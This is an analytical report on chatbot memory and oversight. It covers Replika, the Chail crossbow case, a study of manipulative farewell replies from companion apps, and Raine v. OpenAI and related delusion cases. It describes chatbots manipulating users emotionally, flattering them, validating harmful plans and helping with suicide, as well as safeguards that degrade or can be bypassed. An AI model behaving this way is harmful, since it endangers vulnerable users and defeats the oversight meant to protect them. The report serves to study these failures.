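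Zaman and Hoque's September 2026 study compares health information in users' conversations with health information in ChatGPT's memory. They used 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated in February 2026. They also had memory entries for 766 of these people and grouped the entries by conversation into 7,051 "memory logs". Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, labelled the users' messages and the logs with one of seven types of health information and a privacy risk from 1 to 5. Two researchers checked 200 cases and found the model right in 94%.

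The model's two measures of health information in the memory logs contradict each other. It labeled 41% of the logs as containing health information, compared with 21% of the conversations, which would suggest that ChatGPT saved it disproportionately. But it also gave 82% of the logs a risk of 1, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health data.

The likely cause is a category for age, gender or occupation mentioned as background to a medical question. This category accounts for 62% of the supposed health information in memory. A memory entry usually lacks the surrounding question, so the model may have put ordinary facts about people's jobs in it. Without that category, the shares fall to about 13% of conversations and 16% of logs, a small difference.

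Symptoms made up 16% of the health information in conversations but only 4% in memory. The model classed 125 memory logs and about 6,100 conversations under symptoms. Some of those conversations may have taken place before memory existed or while the user had it turned off. Still, the gap fits the pattern in Dash and colleagues' data, where temporary states were rarely stored.

Zaman and Hoque go further and conclude that memory turns temporary complaints into permanent traits and so raises the risk to privacy. Their risk scores don't show such a rise, since the same share of conversations and logs, 3.6%, fell into the two highest levels. Their examples, in which they had a model replace identifying details, better support the claim that temporary complaints become permanent traits. One begins "User experiences a persistent dry cough" and has no date, so someone reading it a year later would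 take the cough for a current illness.

Both studies cover saved memories from before the June 2026 redesign, so their percentages may not hold for the profiles that ChatGPT now compiles in the background. Repeating the work will be harder because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell in September 2026, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes memory entries. Donors can still share their conversations, but researchers would have no stored memories to compare with them.

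## Replika's stored facts, diary and chat logs

People come to Replika for a relationship more than for help with tasks. They can set up their companion as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. An earlier survey mentioned in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) found that about half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Replika has kept a diary in the companion's voice, and a reviewer might learn more about the relationship from it than from a list of facts.

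### What users can see and change

Replika keeps the profile details that users enter when they sign up. According to the help page *Profile Information*, it also usually remembers their favourite books, music and hobbies, and the friends and relatives they mention. A Memory tab lists what the companion has learned. Users can open, delete or add entries, and can ask the companion what it knows about them.

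Replika describes a "deeper system" beneath the memories visible in the tab, which draws on patterns across the user's whole conversation history. Its help page offers no way to read that system. The page also advises users to let memory run automatically and to delete entries only when necessary, since deletion may weaken the companion's recall. Upvoting a reply in which the companion remembers something correctly helps reinforce the memory, so what the user likes to hear can affect what the companion keeps remembering.

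Replika promises in its App Store listing that the companion remembers the user's people, plans and goals, and checks in without waiting for the user to open the app. This matters for cultivation because a case officer also needs reasons to get back in touch. A stored note that someone has a job interview on Thursday provides a reason to send a message, whether kind or manipulative.

The help page also says the memory system works without keeping a permanent record of users' conversations. It is less clear how long Replika keeps them.

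### What Replika's maker told the Italian regulator

Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, a decision by Italy's data protection authority against Luka, the American company that runs Replika, supplies some of the detail missing from the help pages. In May 2023 Luka told the authority that it had a database of everything users sent through the chat. It used parts of it, with names and other identifiers removed, to improve its language model. It kept the data needed for conversations for as long as a "seamless conversation experience" required, but gave no number of days or months, so a reviewer couldn't know in advance whether last year's chats would still exist.

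Luka also described filters that looked for words and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder. When a filter found a match, the model would change the subject or point the user to self-help resources. People reviewed material to evaluate the model and develop the filters, but the decision's summary of Luka's account contains no mention of alerting anyone to a dangerous conversation.

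The authority had first acted on 2 February 2023, when it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because of the risk to children. Luka blocked the app there. That June the authority suspended the order on conditions that included age checks and a clearer privacy policy. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that, on the date of the original order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way to check users' ages. In May, in a press release headed *AI* (2025), the authority announced the fine and a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model.

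The authority's published decision carries a note that an appeal is pending. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the same authority's fine against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Jurisdiction is also disputed in Luka's case. The company told the authority that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator the lead authority, but the Italian authority found no evidence of one.

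### A diary by an interested author

The diary is harder to document than the facts. Hunt's *The chatbot kept a diary about me*, a journalist's account of befriending a Replika, is named after the diary. Ecosyste.ms' *Replika Diary Export* describes an outside programmer's tool for downloading a user's entries and images from Replika's servers. But none of the help articles listed under Replika's *Memory* in May 2026 was about a diary, so the current app may not offer one to every user, or at all.

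A diary could still be a better record of a relationship than a list of facts. For the woman in the earlier example, whose father died in March, a fact store might hold "User's father died" and "User has a sister". An invented diary entry in the companion's voice might read, "She couldn't sleep again, so we talked until two. I'm glad she has me on Sundays." A reviewer would learn from the entry, but not from the list, that the two talk at night, that this has happened before, and that the companion has some part in how she spends her Sundays.

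But suppose she had said good night at eleven and the companion had begged her to stay. A neutral observer would have recorded that. The diary entry would describe three hours of pressure as a pleasant evening, though nothing in it would be false.

Luka, the company that makes Replika, presents the companion as a character whose mood depends on the user's attention. On a help page about the levels that companions reach as people chat, it promises that "More interaction means a happier Replika with a better mood!" Luka also benefits from that attention, because it sells subscriptions. A diary in the character's voice is likely to describe a long night of chatting as a good night, even if the model has no hidden plan to do so.

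The user can also read the diary, whereas a case officer would never show a source their file. An entry about how much the companion missed the user may bring her back the next day. The diary would then be one of the means of influence that a monitor is supposed to check.

### The messages to Sarai

The useful evidence in the best-documented Replika case came from the chat log. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. He had joined the app on 2 December, so they exchanged an average of more than 200 messages a day.

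*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives dated extracts:

- On 5 December Chail wrote that he was an assassin, and asked whether Sarai still loved him.
- On 11 December he mentioned trying out something to hide his scent, and said he would probably die achieving his purpose. The chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live.
- On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure. The chatbot said it did not think so.
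- On 17 December he named his target: "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen of the royal family."
- On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.
- On 24 December he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

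These replies to Chail look closer to sycophancy than to cultivation. They are inconsistent, and several go along with what he had just written, so they don't look like the work of a system with a plan for him.

Nothing in Hilliard's remarks suggests that anyone read the messages before the arrest. Fortune (2023) reports that Chail had told only the chatbot of his plan. Psychiatrists later discussed the chats in their evidence, and prosecutors highlighted them in court and shared them with journalists. Anyone reading the messages as he sent them would have had eight days' warning from the one that named the Queen. They might not have been sure he meant it, because Replika offered role play and Chail also wrote of himself as a Sith, a villain from *Star Wars*, but the scent killer would have been a reason to take him seriously.

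The court attributed a limited role to the chatbot. Chail had told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that the idea of killing the Queen predated Chail's mental illness and was not a product of it. But Chail had become psychotic by Christmas, and Hilliard considered it a delusion that he believed he was communicating with an angel through the app.

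Two of the psychiatrists thought the chatbot might have made things worse. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, considered him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail was psychotic, but agreed that the supportive programming may have strengthened his intentions. The judge reduced the sentences because of Chail's mental disorder as a whole, taking 14 months off the 80-month starting point for the treason charge before the discount for pleading guilty. Chail was sentenced to a total of nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

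The chatbot may also have helped end the attack. Chail told police that he gave himself up because, while hiding in the grounds, he remembered the chatbot telling him earlier that month that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this.

None of this shows whether persistent memory played a role, including in the answer of 22 December. The remarks don't mention stored facts or a diary, and a long-running chat could have produced every reply in the extracts. Luka told the Italian authority in 2023 that the model based its replies on the latest messages in the conversation, though the database could also hold a user's profile and interests.

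A list of facts might have recorded that Chail called himself an assassin, but not the chatbot's reassurance about acting early or its advice to live.

### What companions reply to "goodbye"

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, a smaller kind of influence that is much easier to count. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

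Replies that pressed a departing user to stay appeared in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced none, so companion apps don't need such replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or offered the user something to stay for.

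These replies did not depend on knowing the user. The researchers opened a new Replika profile for every conversation, and used new accounts or chats on the other apps.

One experiment then tested whether the tactics work on people. In it, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and sent a farewell. Each received one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

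| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

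The paper found that people sent up to 14 times as many messages as after a neutral goodbye, a ratio that is so large because hardly anyone wrote more after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic kept people chatting for less than two minutes, and they didn't enjoy themselves more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led some people to answer the pushier replies. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

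A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after chats of 5 and 15 minutes. This doesn't show what months of shared history would add. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that tactics relying on guilt might work better in longer or more intimate relationships.

The "one more thing" reply kept people longest, and it was also the tactic they minded least. When 1,137 other participants read the replies, it made them no more likely than a neutral goodbye did to want to quit the app or warn others about it. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulation would probably miss this tactic.

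The study can't show whether anyone designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have been possessive because their creators wanted drama. Replika combines language models with scripted dialogue, so a reviewer would need to know whether a clingy line came from a model or a human scriptwriter.

A store of facts about the user would normally show none of the six tactics. At most, it might include "User often stays up late talking", which makes the late nights sound like her own habit. A diary might say that the companion hated to see her go, which presents the pressure as affection. The chat log would show her goodbye, the companion's reply and how long she stayed, and a program could count replies that use the tactics across thousands of users.

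### Character.AI's pins and parental reports

Character.AI, whose users talk to a large cast of invented characters, gives them more control over memory. Users can pin messages they want a character to remember, including the character's own, and write a short note of fixed facts for a chat.

In March 2025 the company also introduced a weekly email for parents of teenage users. It lists the average time spent on the app each day, the characters the teenager talked to most and the time spent with each, but leaves out the messages. A parent could see use rise from one hour a day to four, which neither Replika's Memory tab nor a set of pins would show. The parent could not see whether a character had begged the teenager to stay. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, so these reports now have less to cover.

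## Raine v. OpenAI, where memory is both alleged cause and evidence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first for homework. He later told it about his anxiety and several suicide attempts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025.

Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* brings claims that include wrongful death, negligence and defective design. It alleges that ChatGPT's memory was one of the features that made Adam dependent on the chatbot, and that it was also a record of danger that OpenAI held and did not act on. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no court has decided which side is right.

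### Two allegations about the same memory

GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had memory on by default, and he left it on. His parents allege that ChatGPT collected information about his principles, values, tastes, philosophical beliefs and influences, and tailored its replies to them. They allege that over time it built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" that kept him engaged and made ChatGPT seem to understand him better than any person could.

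Elsewhere the parents treat memory as evidence. They allege it recorded that Adam was 16, that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", and that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. In their view, any reasonable system would have recognised an emergency, suggested he get help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. They allege that OpenAI had instead programmed ChatGPT to ignore the accumulated evidence and assume innocent intent in each new interaction.

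Both allegations could be true, because stored entries can make a chatbot's replies warmer and more familiar even if no program checks them for signs of danger.

But "psychiatric profile" is the lawyers' phrase. The contents that Raine and Raine list are mostly values and tastes, much like the lasting preferences that Dash and colleagues found in other people's saved memories. Their passages on memory quote only two words from what was saved, "primary lifeline", and no entry about suicide. OpenAI's policy of not saving health details unless asked may have kept such entries out, although it often failed for other users.

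Memory is only one of several alleged causes. The parents also blame ChatGPT's flattery, its human-like manner and two changes OpenAI made to its instructions for handling conversations about suicide. They link the second change, in February 2025, to a rise in Adam's use from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. Memory had been on since he started, but its contents presumably grew over the same months, so the timing can't separate the effect of memory from that of the February change.

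One exchange shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of memory. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes a message from March in which Adam told ChatGPT that it knew more about him than his brother did. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, whereas it had "seen it all". The model could have written this without stored entries, because Adam had just made the comparison himself, but months of accurate recall would have made the claim easier to believe.

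The parents allege that ChatGPT was "cultivating a relationship" with Adam while drawing him away from his family. They allege that OpenAI's aim was to keep users engaged and win market share. Their case is therefore about engagement tuning and sycophancy, not a chatbot with its own plans for a user.

### Which version of memory he had

OpenAI announced the chat history upgrade on 10 April 2025, the day before Adam died. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT memory update, now for pro subscribers only*, reported on 11 April that the more expensive Pro plan had the feature and that Plus would get it soon. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) also reports that Pro came first. Adam subscribed to Plus, so he probably never had the upgrade, and had it for a day at most.

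The allegations must mainly concern saved memories, which Adam could have read and deleted. The phrases the parents quote from OpenAI also describe this older design, in which ChatGPT would "save those details as a memory".

This casts doubt on one of the three facts the parents attribute to memory, Adam's daily hours. A saved entry would be unlikely to include that figure unless he had mentioned it. The profile Willison extracted after the upgrade did contain activity statistics, but Adam's saved list would not have. A few paragraphs later, the parents give a nearly identical figure, 3.7 hours, as part of OpenAI's user analytics. Both numbers probably come from those analytics.

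On 10 April, and again in its final conversation with Adam, ChatGPT referred to a date in August that he had earlier named for his death. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it started each interaction afresh. The date might have come from a saved memory or from earlier in the same chat; the complaint does not identify which.

Memory could matter more than usual in a very long chat. Raine and Raine put Adam's peak use at over 650 messages a day. If those averaged 200 tokens each, a day's conversation would come to 130,000 tokens, slightly more than GPT-4o could process at once. Anything from earlier weeks could then have reached the model only through memory, or because Adam repeated it.

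### Four kinds of record

The parents draw their figures from at least four kinds of record, though they often write as if OpenAI had a single system that tracked Adam. Each kind would have given a monitor different information.

| Record | What it covers | What the parents report from it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entries | Facts about the user that the model chose to save | His age and the words "primary lifeline" |
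| Risk scores | One message or image at a time | 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90% |
| Usage statistics | When and for how long he used ChatGPT | An average of 3.7 hours a day by March, often past 2 a.m. |
| Transcripts | Everything Adam and ChatGPT wrote | His accounts of suicide attempts, and ChatGPT's replies |

Usage statistics alone could not have distinguished Adam from a teenager who stayed up writing a novel with ChatGPT. The parents' usage statistics include the share of his conversations that had mental health themes, 67%, but a person or program must have read the conversations to calculate it.

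The two memory entries would have been more useful to a monitor. When a 16-year-old calls a chatbot his primary lifeline, that is a good reason to look further, even if the list contains nothing else of concern. The list would not have shown how ChatGPT had answered him.

Only the transcripts could do that. In late March, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was wise to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed that their chat be the first place where someone really saw him. A supervisor reviewing a human counsellor would flag both replies.

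The risk scores come from OpenAI's moderation software, a classifier that estimates the probability that a message or image belongs to a category such as self-harm or violence. The parents allege that it ran in the background of every conversation. They do not explain how they got the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside programmers, so the lawyers could have run it on Adam's messages afterwards. In that case the scores would show what the software could detect, but not what information anyone at OpenAI had at the time.

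Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that OpenAI flags such messages internally but calls neither the parents nor the authorities. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) confirms part of this. At the time, the company sent conversations to human reviewers if a user seemed to be planning to harm others, and could report an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

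### How the last image could score zero

A few hours before his mother found him, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations. His parents allege that the software scored the image 0% for self-harm risk, although it had correctly identified injuries in photographs he sent in March and on 4 April.

The likeliest explanation is that the classifier judged the picture by itself. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th message or image. A message-level classifier computes

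$$s_i = f(x_i)$$

and flags the item if $s_i$ is above some threshold $\tau$. The earlier photographs showed wounds, which are visible in the image. The last one showed an object, and its meaning depended on months of messages that were not part of $x_i$.

ChatGPT's reply supports this explanation. The language model received the conversation along with the picture, and it answered, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." So one of OpenAI's systems had the information needed to understand the photograph when another scored it at zero.

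OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its systems had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, and said it was tuning the thresholds. A lower threshold would catch more borderline messages, but detecting an image that scored zero would require a classifier that considers more context.

A user-level view could be as simple as a weekly count of flagged items:

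$$N_w = \sum_{i \in w} \mathbf{1}[s_i > \tau]$$

$N_w$ rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025, according to the parents' figures. A monitor could have put the account under review because of that rise, even if each message seemed ambiguous, and the review would then have been under way when he sent the last photograph. His age and late-night use would have strengthened the case for a review.

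Those two figures don't describe the whole period. From the start of December to 11 April is about 19 weeks, so 377 flags average about 20 a week. If the count began at two or three a week, some later weeks must have had far more than 20. The parents also don't specify whether the total includes ChatGPT's own messages. A reviewer would want the count for every week, with each side of the conversation counted separately.

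Raine and Raine allege that OpenAI had the technology to examine patterns across whole chat sessions, and that applying it to Adam's conversations "would have revealed" increasing isolation and explicit planning. The conditional wording leaves open whether OpenAI did this analysis.

Any such system would also flag many people. Tuquero calculates from an October 2025 OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. Matthew Raine says Altman has estimated that 1,500 people a week may discuss suicide with it and then take their own lives. If all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million, that would be one in 800. Both numbers are rough, but if they are close, a single flag is weak evidence about any one person, and a trend over months would be worth having. Offering support to everyone flagged would still make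 sense, since it does little harm when the alarm is false.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT at first refers a user who expresses suicidal intent to a crisis hotline (988 in the United States), as it was trained to do, but after many messages over a long period gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

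OpenAI does not explain why this happens. One possible reason is that the conversation $c$ grows while the developer's instructions $s$ stay the same length, so the instructions make up a shrinking share of the input. A long chat would also contain many earlier replies in the same intimate tone, which the model tends to continue.

The parents point to test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The parents conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single questions. The length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop, because the longer test may also have used harder requests.

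OpenAI had solved neither the weakening of safeguards within one chat nor the separate problem of forgetting between chats. It wrote that it was researching ways to make ChatGPT respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one conversation and later started another. By then, ChatGPT had been remembering people's tastes and plans between chats for over a year, but OpenAI was still working out how to make it remember signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's later safety summaries address this gap. The gap supports the parents' claim that accumulated evidence went unused, but it does not show that OpenAI deliberately programmed ChatGPT to ignore that evidence.

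### OpenAI's answer and the trouble with excerpts

OpenAI filed its response on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy and argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he reached out to had ignored his cries for help.

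The company also argued that Adam broke its rules. Gizmodo lists three alleged violations: using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. On the last point, The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

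If Adam had been suicidal for years, as OpenAI's answer says, it is harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. But OpenAI knows about those years because he told ChatGPT, so the same messages add to the evidence its systems had that he was at risk. OpenAI's argument about parental permission is similarly weakened if, as the parents allege, memory had recorded that he was 16.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats that need more context. The amended complaint gives some grounds for the objection. In one exchange, the parents reduce a reply with crisis resources to a few words in brackets, then quote at length ChatGPT's next reply, which came after Adam had given a different reason for asking. With the missing reply restored, the exchange would support both OpenAI's point that he disguised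 his intentions and the parents' point that one sentence was enough to get past the safeguard.

The complaint quotes another of ChatGPT's replies at two lengths. Adam had written that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. In the short version, ChatGPT tells him that he doesn't owe them survival and offers to draft a suicide note. In the longer version, it also says that his parents would carry the loss for the rest of their lives and remarks on how powerful his existence was. The added context softens the reply but doesn't change what was wrong with it, because the offer is still there. The complaint also gives two dates for the exchange, five days before his death and 10 April, and the discrepancy would matter to anyone reconstructing how the danger developed.

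OpenAI's figure of "more than 100 times" doesn't show when the referrals came or what ChatGPT wrote next. The parents don't deny that there were referrals, but they allege that ChatGPT answered several of Adam's most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to reach out for help and then continued the conversation. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit focused on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation doesn't interrupt harmful engagement.

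The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that the Washington Post found 74 suicide warnings in account data from the family's lawyers. OpenAI's count is higher, possibly because it includes every suggestion that the teen talk to someone he trusted.

A memory entry such as "User has been referred to crisis support many times" would therefore be accurate but could still give a monitor false reassurance. "User calls ChatGPT his primary lifeline" could make ChatGPT's conduct look worse than it was, because it omits every time ChatGPT urged him to turn to someone else. The full transcripts would correct both impressions, though they contain only Adam's account of what happened at home.

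OpenAI recommends reading the transcripts in full, but the public can't yet do so because the company submitted them to the court under seal. In an update on 17 December 2025, OpenAI reported that the family wanted to keep only a selected portion sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision on the rest.

### The case as of December 2026

After a hearing on 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate Raine v. OpenAI with other suits against the company in California's state courts, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Some of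 the other suits against OpenAI also cite memory.

The group has grown since. At a hearing on 24 July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years.

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service is unsettled, and product liability law covers only products. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls it a "software based service". In a separate case against Character.AI's developer, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on particular design features. This gives the Raines a legal reason to present default-on memory as a design feature, apart from any effect it had on Adam. The court may also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects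 a chatbot's replies as speech.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. If the case reaches trial, Adam's dated memory entries and the text the model received before each reply would be the best evidence of what memory contributed.

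## The April 2025 memory update and delusional attachments

Some ChatGPT users who developed delusions in the spring of 2025 blame the chat history upgrade that OpenAI announced the day before Adam Raine died, though Raine himself probably never had it. Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* collects several of these users' stories and suggests that the upgrade set off a wave of such cases.

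"AI psychosis" is a popular term, not a recognized diagnosis, for losing touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot. People may come to believe that the chatbot is conscious or that they share a mission with it. One man told Dupré that his former wife thinks she discovered powerful spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He had phoned another husband in the same position, and they worked out that both marriages began to fail after 10 April, the date of the memory update.

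### What memory is supposed to have done

Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur from Ohio, grew up in an abusive religious community that he calls a cult. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that he asked ChatGPT for parenting advice that spring, and the conversation moved to his childhood. ChatGPT adopted what he called a motherly tone. It told him he was teaching it empathy and had discovered a new way to train AI. He spent the next six months trying to build a free therapy chatbot, staying up until 2 a.m. and starting again at 6.

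Nicholls is no longer religious, but he told Dupré that ChatGPT's tone became religious as he used it more, and that it kept bringing up painful moments from his youth. He felt manipulated and could find no explanation "other than the long-term memory". Memory could plausibly have kept supplying the chatbot with these experiences, but so could a very long chat, and neither article quotes a stored entry. ChatGPT also told him he had made a discovery, which it could have done without memory.

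Micky Small, a Los Angeles screenwriter, told CBS News that many people's spirals, as she calls them, began "because of that memory change". Hers started when she asked ChatGPT how long they had been working on stories together. It said a year and a half, which was about right, but added that it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer. It then described her past lives and promised her a soulmate named Aven. The correct figure may have come from memory, since the profile that Willison extracted from ChatGPT included the age of his account. That accurate answer may have made the invented claims that followed easier to believe.

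The effect of memory is easiest to see in the case of Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and council member in Utah who had no delusions. According to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, he told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of plans for a trip. When he later asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce was stretching him thin, and when he complained about work, it blamed the divorce again. He objected, but it "wouldn't let go of it". Dupré identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT, though the original article doesn't name it or link the episode to April 2025. Del Rosario now uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, so a reviewer of any one chatbot would see only part of his life.

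Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in the autumn of 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and Altman the following January. Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026) quotes her allegation that GPT-4o used stored information "in order to create deeper intimacy". She also blames the model's sycophancy and human-like manner. In CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, OpenAI calls the death "very tragic" and says it is reviewing the filings.

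Gordon's attachment began before the update. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports that the complaint dates his emotional dependence to late 2024, when he called the chatbot Juniper and it called him Seeker. 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'* describes an exchange on Valentine's Day 2024 in which he told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see what it would say, and it replied that it appreciated him. By 2025 it was answering "I love you too." Any carryover of the nicknames between chats in 2024 could have come from saved memories but not from the April 2025 upgrade.

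The best evidence that memory played a part comes from Gordon's last conversation, a 289-page chat that he started on 8 October 2025. The next day ChatGPT helped him turn a favourite children's book into what the suit calls a "suicide lullaby", using details from his childhood. Dupré reports that in the logs, ChatGPT refers to past conversations about his childhood and interests. Unless Gordon had repeated those details in the new chat, they came from memory. The replies that presented death as peaceful are the more serious part of the complaint, and ChatGPT could have written them without knowing anything about him.

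The model's manner also seems to have mattered to Gordon. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August and brought the old model back within days. Both models presumably had access to his stored memories, yet GPT-5 frustrated him, and on 12 August he greeted GPT-4o with "Hey, it's the old model Juniper!"

### Three changes in one month

The April upgrade changed the memory $m$ that the model received. OpenAI also changed the model itself, $\theta$, twice in the same month.

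| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's leaders receive a surge of strange emails from users |
| 27 March | OpenAI updates GPT-4o |
| 10 April | OpenAI announces memory of past chats for paying users |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases a markedly more sycophantic GPT-4o |
| 27–28 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, then starts withdrawing the new version |
| June | Free users get a lighter form of the memory upgrade |

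The main difficulty for the claim that memory started the wave of delusional attachments is that the emails came before the April 2025 update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the senders thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. An OpenAI and MIT study from the previous autumn also found that heavy users' conversations sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness.

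The late April version can't have started the wave either, since it was fully in use for only about three days. It was running when Small waited in vain for Aven at a beach on 27 April (OPB, *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, 2026). But ChatGPT had promised her a soulmate before then, and it sent her to a bookstore for a second meeting about a month later. By that time OpenAI had long since returned to the previous GPT-4o, presumably the one from 27 March. So for most of the spring, people with the new memory were using it with the March model.

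The late April release also changed how ChatGPT used memory. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy "in some cases", but has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Willison, who had distrusted the memory feature from the start, took this as a sign that memory may contribute to the problem but is not definitely its cause.

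The personal accounts are weak evidence about timing because people reconstructed them afterwards, when Altman's announcement gave them a memorable date. Small, Nicholls and Allan Brooks (a Canadian whose delusion about a mathematical discovery became widely known) also belong to the same support network, the Human Line Project, and have compared their experiences, so their explanations aren't independent. The network began in April 2025, which may make cases from that spring more visible than earlier ones.

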